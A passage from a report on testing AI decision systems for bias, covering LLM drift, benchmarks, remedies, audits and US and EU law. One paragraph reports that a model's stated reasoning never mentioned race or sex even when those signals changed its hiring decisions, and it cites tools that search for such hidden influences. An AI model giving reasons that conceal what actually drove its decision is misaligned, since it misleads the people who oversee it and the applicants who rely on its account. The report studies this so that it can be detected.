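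The main measure was the extra money for founders from elite universities. Facchini chose this measure because the effect was large and appeared in all the models, which makes changes easier to see. Education is not a protected characteristic, and investors may have sound reasons to value it. The study therefore shows how long a measured preference lasts, but does not establish whether this one is unfair.

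The preference appeared in all 16 runs on the original pitch. In the October round, it held in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch, and all three exceptions came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models did not last as well as the preference. The table gives the elite advantage in euros and, in brackets, in standard deviations of the amounts.

| Model in September 2025 | What happened to it | Elite advantage | Model in September 2026 | Elite advantage |
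|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Still served; shutdown set for January 2027 | €16,950 (0.47) | GPT-4.1 | €12,966 (0.37) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Shut down | €32,141 (0.42) | Gemini 3.7 Flash | €21,051 (0.41) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Withdrawn from the hosting service used | €31,421 (0.24) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | €75,055 (0.77) |
| Mistral Large (2024) | Retired | €24,084 (0.23) | Mistral Large (2025) | €19,691 (0.51) |

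Only GPT-4.1 was still available under its old name, and its elite advantage had fallen by about a fifth. An advantage for French names had disappeared, and a penalty for Chinese universities had shrunk by 60%. The prompts were identical in both years, and a joint test of nine such effects shows that the overall pattern changed (p = 0.005).

The fall in the elite advantage is less certain. It is statistically significant if each call counts as a separate observation, but not if each of the 36 founder names counts as one. Counting names is cautious, because every name appeared with every university. A repeat five weeks after the second round gave 0.38, close to the second round's 0.37, so ordinary variation between runs is a less likely explanation for the drop from 0.47.

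The successor models showed less bias on some measures and more on others. DeepSeek's older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and gave the elite founders it funded €30,435 more than the others it funded. Its successor funded elite founders 33 percentage points more often but gave them only €9,403 more. A tester who compared only the amounts would have seen a large improvement. For Mistral, the gap in amounts shrank in euros but more than doubled in standard deviations, because the new model's amounts varied much less. Testers should choose which unit to rely on before seeing the results, and report the other beside it.

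Facchini tested three of the four successor models a year after the originals, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the new model from the effect of time. ChatGPT generated the founder names, and nobody checked how people perceive them. Facchini also developed the theory and most of the hypotheses after the first two rounds. These weaknesses affect the exact effect sizes more than the finding that three of the four tested models were no longer available within a year.

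### Version drift and product drift

Facchini distinguishes two ways a supplier can make a test result out of date. In version drift, the model stays the same but the supplier changes how it runs, for example through new safety filters, default settings or hardware. In product drift, the supplier replaces or removes the model. On 8 October 2026, for instance, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so customers who kept the old name in their software received answers from the new model.

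The results alone cannot show whether GPT-4.1 ran with new settings or OpenAI substituted another model without announcing it. The 2025 responses don't record which model answered, so this will probably remain unknown. Claude Fable 5.1's elite advantage also rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in five weeks, under the same model name. Facchini repeated the test only once on each model, so the rise could be unusually large variation between runs.

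Suppliers announce most product drift, but often at short notice. Their stated notice periods for generally available models ranged from none to six months. OpenAI and Mistral each promised six months' notice but gave three, in the only two cases where Facchini could compare policy with practice. None of the contracts guaranteed a stable model. An office that needs four months to test a replacement may therefore have to choose between an untested model and no model.

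### Whether benchmarks predict behaviour in realistic tasks

Testing every new model is expensive, so an office might hope to rely on the supplier's results. Suppliers publish these in system cards, which report the tests run on a model before its release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. It covers three subjects under bias: political even-handedness, elections and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ).

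One BBQ question describes a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old at a book club and asks who was forgetful. Without further information, the right answer is "unknown". A second version adds a sentence that identifies the forgetful person. A positive bias score means that wrong answers tend to match stereotypes, and a negative score means that they tend to go against them. The model scored 0.03% on the ambiguous questions and −0.91% on those with the added information, both close to the ideal of zero.

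In Facchini's test, the same model gave female founders more money than male founders with the same pitch. The gap was 0.41 standard deviations (roughly €20,000) in September 2026 and 0.50 in October. Choosing an investment amount leaves more room for a preference because, unlike a BBQ question, it has no correct answer. A BBQ score near zero therefore does not rule out a sizeable gap in a decision, though one model and two tests cannot show how often benchmarks mislead.

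Karvonen and Marks found the same problem within a single task. They told models not to discriminate and had them screen résumés that differed only in signals of race or sex. With a simple prompt, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. When the researchers added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture, the racial gap in Mistral Small rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. Across models and settings, gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black and female candidates.

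The effects were hard to predict. With Meta's company description, three leading models of the time showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking them to reason first removed the gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. Removing the diversity language from the description made little difference.

The models' explanations did not help detect the bias. For 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the demographic signal, but its reasoning never mentioned race or sex. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches for such hidden influences. A language model suggests characteristics that might affect the decision and writes versions of each file with and without them. The program then tests whether decisions change and whether the stated reasons mention the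 characteristic.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on Karvonen and Marks's résumés, and each model had at least one hidden preference for women or Black candidates, mostly of 3 to 5 points. Their search also found influences that nobody had listed in advance, such as a 4-point advantage in one model for candidates with better Spanish. An employer may have good reason to value Spanish, so a person still has to judge whether each influence is justified.

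Newer studies have found less evidence of bias. None of Vohra and Ravikiran's 36 planned comparisons in hiring, lending and medical triage showed a significant demographic gap after correction. For hiring decisions, the interval for the Black–White gap was −0.5 to 0.2 percentage points. But their prompts were a few sentences long, like the simple prompts that hid the bias in 2025. Roy, Majumdar and Deb used job descriptions and screening rules and found little or no name bias in their four models, which suggests that a fuller prompt does not necessarily bring the bias back. Karvonen and Marks's models are also more than a year old, so their exact figures may no longer apply. But because their results depended on the prompt, the organisation has good reason to test with the exact prompt and answer format it will use.

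### A testing routine for the organisation that deploys the model

1. Record the model version for every response. The log should contain the name the office requested, the version the supplier reports, the date, the settings and the full prompt. Where the supplier offers a fixed version, the office should use it instead of a general name that can move to a newer model.
2. Keep a fixed test set of letters, names and prompts, with the rules for reading the answers. The people who write the prompts should not see all of it, or they will adjust the prompts to pass.
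3. Run the test set before any change of model, prompt or settings goes live, and once a month even if nothing seems to have changed. A retirement notice should start a test of the replacement at once, while the office can still run both models on the same day.
4. Sample real use. Each quarter, specialists review a random sample of letters and answers, including cases in which the model recommended no check. They also look for uses that nobody tested, such as caseworkers asking the model to draft refusals.
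5. Collect reports from applicants and staff. Each decision letter should say that a language model was involved and how to report a problem, and each report should link to the log entry.

A user report becomes more useful when the tester turns it into a test. If an applicant suspects that the model treated a letter as less credible because of its grammar, the tester can take 100 letters, write a fluent and a hesitant version of each with the same facts, and compare the recommendations.

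At an assumed price of one cent per call, a monthly test of 4,000 calls costs €480 a year. For wider searches, Arcuschin and colleagues saved about a third of the calls by dropping characteristics once the result was clear. Staff time costs far more than the calls. If specialists need half an hour per case, reviewing a sample of 200 cases each quarter takes 100 hours.

A change that the supplier does not report will not appear in the log. Claude Fable 5.1 returned the same version name in both of Facchini's rounds, so only the repeated test showed a difference. With monthly testing, a change made just after one test can affect applicants for weeks before the next.

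Like other paired tests, the fixed set also cannot show whether the model's mistakes affect one group of real applicants more than others, such as people who write in a second language. To find that out, the office needs the quarterly sample and the outcomes of full checks. If the supplier replaces the model before the office has collected enough cases from a small group, the office has to start that count again.

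## What to do when a test fails

When a fairness test fails, the system is usually still in use, nobody yet knows the cause, and its decisions have already harmed some people. The welfare office can respond in the six steps below. The deadlines are illustrative.

| Step | What the office does | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm the result | Recalculates it from the original records | 3 working days |
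| 2. Limit the harm | Saves the model, settings and logs, then selects applications at random | 10 working days |
| 3. Find the cause | Works through the comparisons in the section on causes | 1 month |
| 4. Choose a remedy | Picks one that addresses that cause | Depends on the remedy |
| 5. Re-test | Repeats the release tests on every metric and group | Before the flags return |
| 6. Make good past decisions | Contacts the people affected and corrects their cases | Starts once the result is confirmed |

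If a wrong result can get somebody arrested, the owner should suspend the system first and confirm the result afterwards.

### Confirming the result and limiting the harm

The office confirms a result by checking the group labels and the number of people behind each rate, since a gap in a small group may be noise. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* describes a test on the COMPAS data in which the gap in equalised odds was 1.000, the largest possible. The test set included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. When groups of fewer than 30 people were excluded, the gap was 0.296, so it was real but much smaller than it first appeared. Ferrara adds that a fixed limit can also miss real gaps in large groups.

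The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, limited the harm from its scoring rule by dropping it. Since June 2023 it has chosen students for checks at random and announced home visits by letter, according to the Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science's *Stand van de Uitvoering* (2026). In a pilot, it also let students send written proof, such as a rental contract, and a large share did. A milder check reduces the harm of every false positive, whichever group the person belongs to. The welfare office could ask for a document before it summons anyone.

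### Finding the cause

DUO's checks had more than one fault. NL Times' *Dutch education agency indirectly discriminated against students with diverse background* (2024) explains that the distance to the parents' home, one factor in the scoring rule, is usually shorter for students with a migration background. According to Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against*, the discrimination grew at every later stage, and 97% of the students in the court cases had a migration background. That figure cannot measure the bias among everyone checked, because it covers only students who went to court, but it is still a good reason to examine the later stages, which removing distance from the rule would not have fixed.

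Automated tools for finding causes can fail without warning. Roy and colleagues built one that distinguishes gaps caused by proxy features from gaps caused by inconsistent labels. On artificial patient records, it was right in all 144 controlled cases, but when they gave it the wrong list of proxies, it recognised none of the 48 gaps that came from the model and gave no warning. The office should therefore remove the suspected cause in a test copy of the system and see whether the gap shrinks.

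### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Remedy | How it works | Cause it addresses | Side effect to test for |
|---|---|---|---|
| New target | Developers train the model to predict a different quantity | The old target stands for the wrong thing | The new records may be incomplete for some groups |
| More or better data | Developers add cases from a group, or specialists correct its labels | Too few examples, or biased records | More records with the same bias change nothing |
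| Reweighting | Some training cases count more than others | Training data give a group too little weight or too many bad outcomes | The model may miss more cases in one group |
| Constraint in training | The training program penalises gaps between groups | The model relies on proxies | Results may get worse for a group without helping another |
| Changed thresholds | The owner moves the score at which the system flags people | An outdated threshold, or scores that are too high for one group | Errors move to other people |
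| More human review | A second person checks some decisions | Unequal overrides, or unreliable scores for one group | Reviewers may add their own bias |
| Narrower use | The owner excludes some people or decisions | The system meets people or tasks it was not built for | Those people return to the old process |
| Earlier version | The owner reinstalls the stored baseline | A recent change to the model or settings | Old faults return, and the population may have changed |
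| Withdrawal | The owner stops using the system | The purpose is wrong, or no repair works | The replacement may also be biased |

A fairness constraint in training can leave a model worse for one group than it needs to be. In tests on American employment data, *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) found that models trained with simple fairness penalties still had room to improve for one group without harming another.

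Recalibration does not reliably close gaps in error rates. In 48 runs by Roy and colleagues, setting a separate threshold for each group always reduced the gap in equalised odds, by 0.285 on average. Recalibrating each group separately made the scores more accurate as probabilities but reduced the gap in only 19 of the runs. Asiaee and Aryan recommend using both methods after base rates change, correcting each group's scores before choosing the thresholds.

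### A threshold correction in numbers

Suppose the office tests 1,000 applications from women and 1,000 from men. Errors appear in 250 of the women's applications and 200 of the men's, and the scores are calibrated for both groups. At a threshold of 50%, the system wrongly flags 90 of the 750 women with correct applications (12%) and 48 of the 800 men (6%). These rates break both the 3-point limit and the 10% ceiling.

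| Threshold, women / men | False positive rate, women | False positive rate, men | Errors found | Flags per 100 | Right decisions, of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 12.0% | 6.0% | 80% | 24.9 | 1,772 |
| 60% / 50% | 8.0% | 6.0% | 72% | 21.6 | 1,766 |
| 50% / 40% | 12.0% | 9.1% | 84% | 27.2 | 1,767 |
| 55% / 45% | 9.9% | 7.0% | 78% | 24.0 | 1,769 |

Raising only the women's threshold spares 30 women a needless check but misses 36 more errors, so the office no longer finds the required three quarters. Lowering only the men's threshold means checking 25 more men with correct applications. It helps no women, so their rate stays above the ceiling.

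Moving both thresholds meets every limit. Among people with correct applications, 16 women gain and 8 men lose. The office misses 18 more errors among women and finds 7 more among men. If the missed errors are overpayments, some of those women may later have to repay a larger debt. Accuracy falls by only 0.15 percentage points, but the result changes for 49 people.

### Threshold correction on eight data sets

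In September 2026, Nithin Narla published the broadest recent test of this method, *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*. Narla used a program from the Fairlearn toolkit that chooses thresholds for each group to equalise selection rates, and applied it to 21 combinations of model and data set in fields such as criminal justice, lending, health and education.

| Selection-rate gap before correction | Combinations | Gap narrowed | Gap widened |
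|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.2 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| 0.05 to 0.2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Below 0.05 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The largest improvements came from law school records, where one model's gap fell from 0.329 to 0.010. Two of the eight evaluations used these records. If only one of the two is counted, the correction narrowed 6 of 11 or 7 of 12 large gaps, depending on which one is kept.

Most of the failures among the large gaps came from tiny groups. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 test records, the correction narrowed 13 of the 14 gaps. In one COMPAS model, the gap had appeared to grow from 0.545 to 0.714, but without the tiny groups it fell from 0.385 to 0.187.

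The remaining failure was a model of students' grades that had almost memorised its training records. The program had chosen thresholds on those same records, where the model's scores were unrealistically good, and the gap on new records grew from 0.235 to 0.363. With thresholds chosen on records held out from training, the gap fell to 0.007. But in the two data sets where Narla tried held-out thresholds, the other two types of model improved less than they had with thresholds chosen on the training records.

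The evidence that correction harms nearly fair systems is much weaker. All four of those combinations come from two lending data sets. Three of the gaps grew, but one rose only from 0.018 to 0.019, and the other two were between types of business. An owner should still measure the gap before correcting it, since a system with almost no gap has little to gain from correction.

The loss of accuracy also varied widely. On the law school records, three models narrowed the gap by nearly the same amount, but one lost 1 percentage point of accuracy and the other two lost about 15. Part of this loss may come from the program's different objective, which was to maximise the average of two accuracies, one for people with the outcome and one for people without it.

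To simulate drift in the CUSUM test, Narla moved each corrected gap 60% of the way back towards its original size. The test therefore does not show how often or how soon corrected gaps return in live systems.

### Corrections that help the wrong group

A buyer who cannot change a supplier's model may have to correct its outputs. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six such corrections in *Fairness Theatre*, using 42,138 student records from a Canadian college. They built a model to stand in for a supplier's system that predicts which students will finish their programmes. Advisers contact the students who are predicted not to finish.

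Two of the corrections assumed that the smaller group was disadvantaged. International students were the smaller group, but the model already predicted success for 92% of them, compared with 76% of domestic students. One correction changed 706 predictions, all in the international group and in the wrong direction. The share of struggling international students the system missed rose from 56% to 77%.

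When the researchers defined the disadvantaged group as the one with fewer predictions of success, the other correction narrowed the gap in predicted success from 16 to 9 points. It also raised the share of struggling domestic students the system missed from 44% to 50%. A prediction of success is not clearly a benefit here, because it means nobody offers the student help. The owner therefore has to decide which error harms students before choosing which group to favour.

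### Equality by making results worse

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, object that many corrections "level down", reaching equality by making results worse for the better-off group or for everyone. They imagine a cancer screening system that misses more cancers in Black patients than in white patients. Developers first improve its detection for Black patients as far as they can, then close the remaining gap by making it miss more cancers in white patients, which helps nobody.

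This happens because developers usually look for the most accurate model that satisfies the equality condition. Changing the least certain decisions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have some of these. In the welfare example, a program designed to keep the gap below 3 points with as little loss of accuracy as possible would move both thresholds rather than raise only the women's.

McConvey and colleagues' results for women and men show how bad the outcome can be.

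| Correction | Struggling students missed, women / men | Successful students flagged, women / men |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% / 41% | 3% / 7% |
| Equalise true positive rates | 84% / 73% | 0.2% / 0.5% |
| Equalise selection rates | 12% / 12% | 41% / 37% |

Equalising true positive rates leaves most struggling students without help. Equalising selection rates flags about half of all students, far more than the advisers could see. The researchers chose the 50% target themselves when they adapted this second method, so another target would give different figures. Narla found something similar in loan data. One model's predicted default rates became nearly equal across income groups, but they rose from under 4% to about 40% in each group, while the actual default rate was 20%.

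Mittelstadt and colleagues would use gaps between groups to detect problems, but would respond by setting minimum standards for every group, which they call levelling up. The toolkit *OxonFair* (2024) can do this, for example by requiring a diagnostic model to find at least 70% of cases in each group. Minimum standards do not entirely remove the risk of levelling down. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that an owner who equalises the share of each group that reaches the minimum could do so by lowering that share in every group.

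A better safeguard is to combine the equality condition with a baseline for each group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* argues that this makes levelling down impossible. The welfare office could rule that no correction may raise any group's false positive rate. This rule would forbid moving both thresholds, because that would subject eight more men to needless checks. If the office raised only the women's threshold far enough, it would miss too many errors, so it would need a better model or more accurate data.

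Some losses are unavoidable, however, because capacity is limited, and *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) distinguishes these from levelling down. If a hospital programme has 100 places and gives ten more of them to sicker Black patients, ten other patients lose theirs. The sicker patients benefit from those places, whereas the missed diagnoses in the cancer example benefit no one.

### Whether thresholds may differ by group

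The other common objection is that separate thresholds for women and men are themselves discrimination. The U.S. Code's *Unlawful employment practices* (1995) forbids employers to "use different cutoff scores" on employment tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. For government agencies, according to *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020), there is a significant likelihood that most methods of equalising results between groups would violate the constitutional rule against classifying people by protected characteristics.

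European law may leave slightly more room. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (2024) compares group thresholds to quotas. Under the EU court's case law on hiring, merit must decide and group preference can only break ties, so a correction limited to nearly equal candidates might be lawful. *Towards a Flexible Framework for Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) adds that correction is harder to justify if the original result was legally justified, for instance because the groups really differ in the outcome. The welfare example has this problem, since its scores are calibrated and women do make more errors.

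An alternative to separate thresholds is to build the correction into training so that the finished model never reads the group field. However, *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (2022) argues that such models can still infer group membership from other data and treat people differently because of it, just as separate thresholds do.

The law leaves open remedies that apply the same rule to everybody. An owner can usually choose a better target, correct faulty labels or move a single threshold for everyone. The American statute gives employers a reason to look for such remedies, because they can be liable for refusing a less harmful alternative. The office should therefore try these remedies first, and take legal advice before it uses a protected characteristic in live decisions.

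### Making good past decisions

Repairing the system does not help people it has already harmed, and often nobody can identify them all. In the welfare example, the system wrongly flagged 90 women. At the men's rate it would have wrongly flagged 45, but no record shows which of the 90 were flagged because of the bias. The office should therefore offer redress to all 90 and reopen any refusal or repayment demand that followed from a flag.

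DUO faced this problem on a much larger scale. In November 2024 the Dutch government decided to reverse the penalties of about 10,000 students, according to DutchNews.nl's *10,000 students accused of grant fraud to be refunded* (2024). In *Studiefinanciering* (2026), a letter to parliament, the Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science accepted liability for further damage and announced compensation.

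| Students | Offer |
|---|---|
| About 12,000 who had a home visit but no penalty | €500 |
| About 10,000 who had a penalty | €2,000 plus interest, or an individual assessment |
| Up to 4,000 visited in pilots between 2009 and 2012 | The same sums, but they must come forward |

DUO will contact the first 22,000 students itself. It cannot do this for students from the pilots because its records are incomplete, which is a good reason to keep logs for as long as the law permits. Students who choose an individual assessment lose the fixed offer and may receive less.

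Some of the money will go to students who broke the rules. The ministry accepts this because it treats all the penalties as based on unlawfully obtained evidence. Paying fixed sums also avoids thousands of individual investigations, yet administration is still about half of the scheme's expected €80 million cost. Some students doubted that DUO could judge its own mistakes fairly, but the ministry kept it in charge and reserved €4 million for independent legal help. The ministry expects to finish in 2030, seven years after DUO stopped using the rule.

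### When to withdraw a system

An owner should withdraw a system if any of these conditions holds:

- The owner cannot justify the system's purpose, or has no acceptable target for it to predict.
- A serious harm can occur before any safeguard would catch it.
- No remedy meets all the limits by a deadline set in advance.
- The owner lacks the data to measure the harm and cannot collect them safely.
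- A simpler process, such as random selection, serves the purpose as well.
- The supplier refuses the tests or changes that a repair requires.

In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) studied 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms. In 24 of them, the organisation abandoned the algorithm. The researchers chose well-documented cases, so this is not a typical success rate. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut the hours of home care for disabled people, and no one in the state could tell one of them why. The state took three years to abandon the algorithm, and did so after a court ruled against it. If the state had set a deadline before release, it would have had to justify keeping the system.

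A failed test may show that the system should be withdrawn rather than repaired. Amsterdam, for example, stopped Smart Check after the system missed its main objectives as well as its fairness goal. The money already spent is not a reason to continue, because it is gone whether or not the system is withdrawn.

Withdrawal can also be temporary. DUO is developing a new selection model but does not have enough reliable data from past checks to validate it. Its random checks should help provide that data, because they include students the old rule would have ignored. Until a new model passes its release tests, the owner has to test the replacement process too, using the same metrics and groups.

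## Independent audits and legal duties

So far, the welfare office has tested its own system. It holds all the records, but it has an interest in the result, since a failed test can mean compensating applicants and withdrawing a system it paid for. Outside testers reduce this conflict of interest but usually have access to less information.

| Type | Who usually pays | What the testers can see | What they can establish |
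|---|---|---|---|
| Internal testing | The owner | All records, outcomes and staff | Error rates by group, and often their cause |
| Audit by a hired outsider | The owner or a funder | Whatever the client shares | The same, as far as the shared data allow |
| Audit by an independent outsider | A university, newsroom or charity | Often only the outputs and public documents | Whether the outputs differ between groups |
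| Assurance | The organisation that wants it | Results, documents and staff, at several points in the system's life | Whether the organisation builds and runs the system well, as well as how it performs |

The computer scientist Danaé Metaxa describes an audit as probing a system and measuring its outputs without access to its internals (quoted in Scheffler, 2026, *Opening AI's black box*). The correspondence tests of language models worked this way.

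An independent auditor may not get access to a system at all. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) reports that Amnesty International could not get access to a system that links people's records in the Indian state of Telangana, so Amnesty published its method and human rights findings instead of a full audit. A court can solve this problem by ordering an examination. In Buenos Aires, court-ordered examinations of a facial recognition system showed that it had been used to search for more than 15,000 people who were not on the list of fugitives, although the law allowed searches only for people on that list.

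The labels for these audits are inconsistent. Auditors often call a hired outsider a "second party" and an independent one a "third party". But *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) counts anyone outside the team that builds and runs the system as a third party, even a firm the owner hires. Readers of an audit report should therefore check who paid for it and who could have stopped its publication.

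Kim and colleagues use "assurance", a term from accounting, to mean examining both a system's results and how people produced them, with the aim of improving the system. An audit, in their usage, mostly judges results after release. Their assurance prototype includes interview questions for everyone from managers to affected communities, and a rubric for comparing each stage of the work with good practice. They tried it on two systems and interviewed six experts, whose responses gave it early support. The study did not test whether a better process leads to fairer results. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, has a similar limit because it covers an organisation's procedures and documents. A buyer cannot take it as evidence that a particular system treats groups equally.

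### What the law requires in each phase

The table shows some of the main duties as of December 2026. None of these laws has separate rules for the stabilisation phase.

| Law | Before release | In live use | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider tests the system and looks for bias | The provider monitors it under a written plan | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
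| New York City, Local Law 144 | The employer obtains a bias audit | A new audit every year | 2023 |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | The organisation tells people that it uses the system | It explains unfavourable decisions and corrects wrong data | 1 January 2027 |
| California, rules on automated decisions | The business gives a more detailed notice | It offers an opt-out or a human appeal, with exceptions | 1 January 2027 |

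### The EU AI Act

Most of the duties in the AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, concern high-risk systems. The Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system, from deployers, who use it. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits. Annex I covers products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

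Article 9 of the EU AI Act will require providers to test a system before release against metrics and thresholds they have set in advance. Article 10 will require them to detect, prevent and correct biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights. The Act does not name a fairness metric or set a limit, so two providers could test similar hiring tools in different ways. Outsiders will not usually check these choices, because biometric systems are the only Annex III use that currently involves notified bodies, the outside organisations that assess compliance. Providers of other Annex III systems, such as those used for benefits, will assess their own compliance.

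Article 72 will require the provider to monitor the system's performance throughout its life after release. The European Commission was going to prescribe a template for the monitoring plan, but the 2026 amendments replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. Providers of Annex III systems will then have three months to use the template before their duties begin. The provider of a welfare model will also depend on the welfare office for data on outcomes, so their contract should specify which figures the office supplies and how often.

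Many existing systems will be exempt from these duties for years. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system on the market before the new date has to comply only if it changes substantially afterwards, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. New copies of an older system are treated the same way, as long as the design stays the same. The rule gives private owners a reason to put off major repairs, which could bring a system under the full set of duties.

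### Permission to use sensitive data

The new Article 4a allows organisations to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, health or religion, to detect and correct bias. The Act previously gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a, which already applies, extends it to deployers and to other AI systems, but does not oblige these newly included organisations to test anything. Sex and age are not legally classed as sensitive data, so the welfare office does not need Article 4a to compare women with men, though ordinary data protection law still applies.

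Several conditions affect how a tester can work:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and the organisation records why.
- It replaces names with codes, limits access and prevents reuse of the data for other purposes.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

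The third condition, read literally, stops the welfare office from giving its applicants' ethnicity to an outside auditor. The welfare office could run the auditor's program itself and return the totals, as Amsterdam did for journalists. Asking a statistics office for group totals, as DUO did, probably avoids the problem too, since the welfare office never holds the sensitive data. Guessing ethnicity from names is harder to defend, because a regulator may doubt that such inaccurate data are strictly necessary.

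The fourth condition makes long-term monitoring harder. An office that deletes individual records after a repair cannot later recalculate its baseline with a new metric. Before deleting anything, it should therefore store complete confusion matrices for each group, including combined groups, provided that the groups are large enough that nobody can be identified.

### The draft standard on bias

Harmonised standards translate the Act's general duties into technical requirements. If a provider follows one, authorities assume it meets the duties that the standard covers, which is called a presumption of conformity. The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is a draft.

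*Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) sets out measures to have the European standards ready by the end of 2026. The two standards bodies asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The entry for the bias standard from DIN, the German standards body, *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), schedules the English draft for November 2026. That draft is unlikely to become a finished standard by the end of December, and the finished standard will give no presumption of conformity until the Commission publishes a reference to it.

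The draft standard covers bias in data and in models, including bias that the provider and deployer do not want "according to their specification of the AI system". An owner who specifies the wrong target could perhaps follow such a standard carefully and still run a biased system. The same objection applies to audits that take the objective as given.

### New York City's yearly audit

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to require bias audits of hiring algorithms. An employer that uses a covered tool must get an independent audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. The law does not set a minimum ratio, so an employer can comply even if its tool's ratios are low.

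According to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, fewer than 5% of covered employers published an audit, and those that did reported acceptable results. The percentage is a weak measure of compliance, because the law covers only tools that largely replace or substantially assist human judgement, and outsiders can seldom tell which employers use them. Some employers that published no audit may have broken the law, and others may have decided that it did not apply to them. The favourable results are also weak evidence, because employers with bad results have the most reason not to publish.

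An impact ratio also ignores qualifications and, as at pymetrics, can hide failures in individual jobs.

### Colorado and California

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The new law, signed on 14 May 2026, removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). It focuses on telling people about automated decisions and giving them ways to respond.

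Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, compares Colorado's law with California's new rules. Colorado's law covers technology that makes, guides or assists an important decision, if the output has more than a trivial influence. California's rules apply only when a business decides without human involvement, and a reviewer counts as involved only if they understand the output, consider other information and can change the decision. If a recruiter reviews each result in this way, a hiring tool could fall under Colorado's law but not California's rules.

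A rejected applicant in Colorado can learn what part the software played in the decision and correct wrong data, but she cannot learn from one explanation whether the software rejects women more often. California's rules give employers a more direct reason to test. A business does not have to offer an opt-out or a human appeal for a tool that only assesses ability to do the job, as long as the tool works and does not unlawfully discriminate. An employer that relies on this exception will need evidence that the tool meets both conditions.

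A legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay Colorado's starting date, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The state published draft rules on 6 October 2026 and held a hearing on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. The draft kept the starting date of 1 January 2027, though the attorney general's office said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adapt.

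The law voids contract clauses that require one party to cover another's liability for that other party's discriminatory use of the technology, according to Holland & Knight (2026). An employer that buys a system therefore cannot pass this risk to its supplier by contract, which gives it more reason to test the system itself.

### US federal policy

Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice can be unlawful because it harms one group disproportionately without a sufficient reason, even if nobody intended to discriminate. Most group metrics in fairness testing are meant to detect this kind of harm. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Justice Department to stop using the doctrine in civil rights enforcement, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports. The commission also deleted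 its guidance on adverse impact in hiring software. The Justice Department's 2026 opinion, described in the section on metrics, likewise moves away from the doctrine.

An executive order cannot repeal a statute, and it does not bind private plaintiffs or state authorities. The law firm Fisher Phillips expected fewer federal cases but more claims by state agencies and groups of applicants. Employers who stop testing because federal agencies have lost interest would take a considerable risk.

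### The Workday case

The leading private case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company in 2023. He says that employers using its platform rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 16 May 2025 | Judge Rita Lin provisionally allows applicants to join the age claim as a group |
| 22 June 2026 | Lin refuses to dismiss claims under California law, and a claim that the software uses gaps in employment as a proxy for disability |
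| 10 November 2026 | Workday opposes group claims on race, sex, age and disability, and asks the court to dissolve the age group |

The June ruling could widen suppliers' liability. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, explains that Workday may be liable under California law even for applicants and jobs in other states, because it allegedly directed the conduct from its California headquarters. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology considers only qualifications. It has also argued that the federal age discrimination law gives job applicants no disparate-impact claim. According to HR Dive, two federal appeals courts have agreed, but the California district court rejected that argument in 2017.

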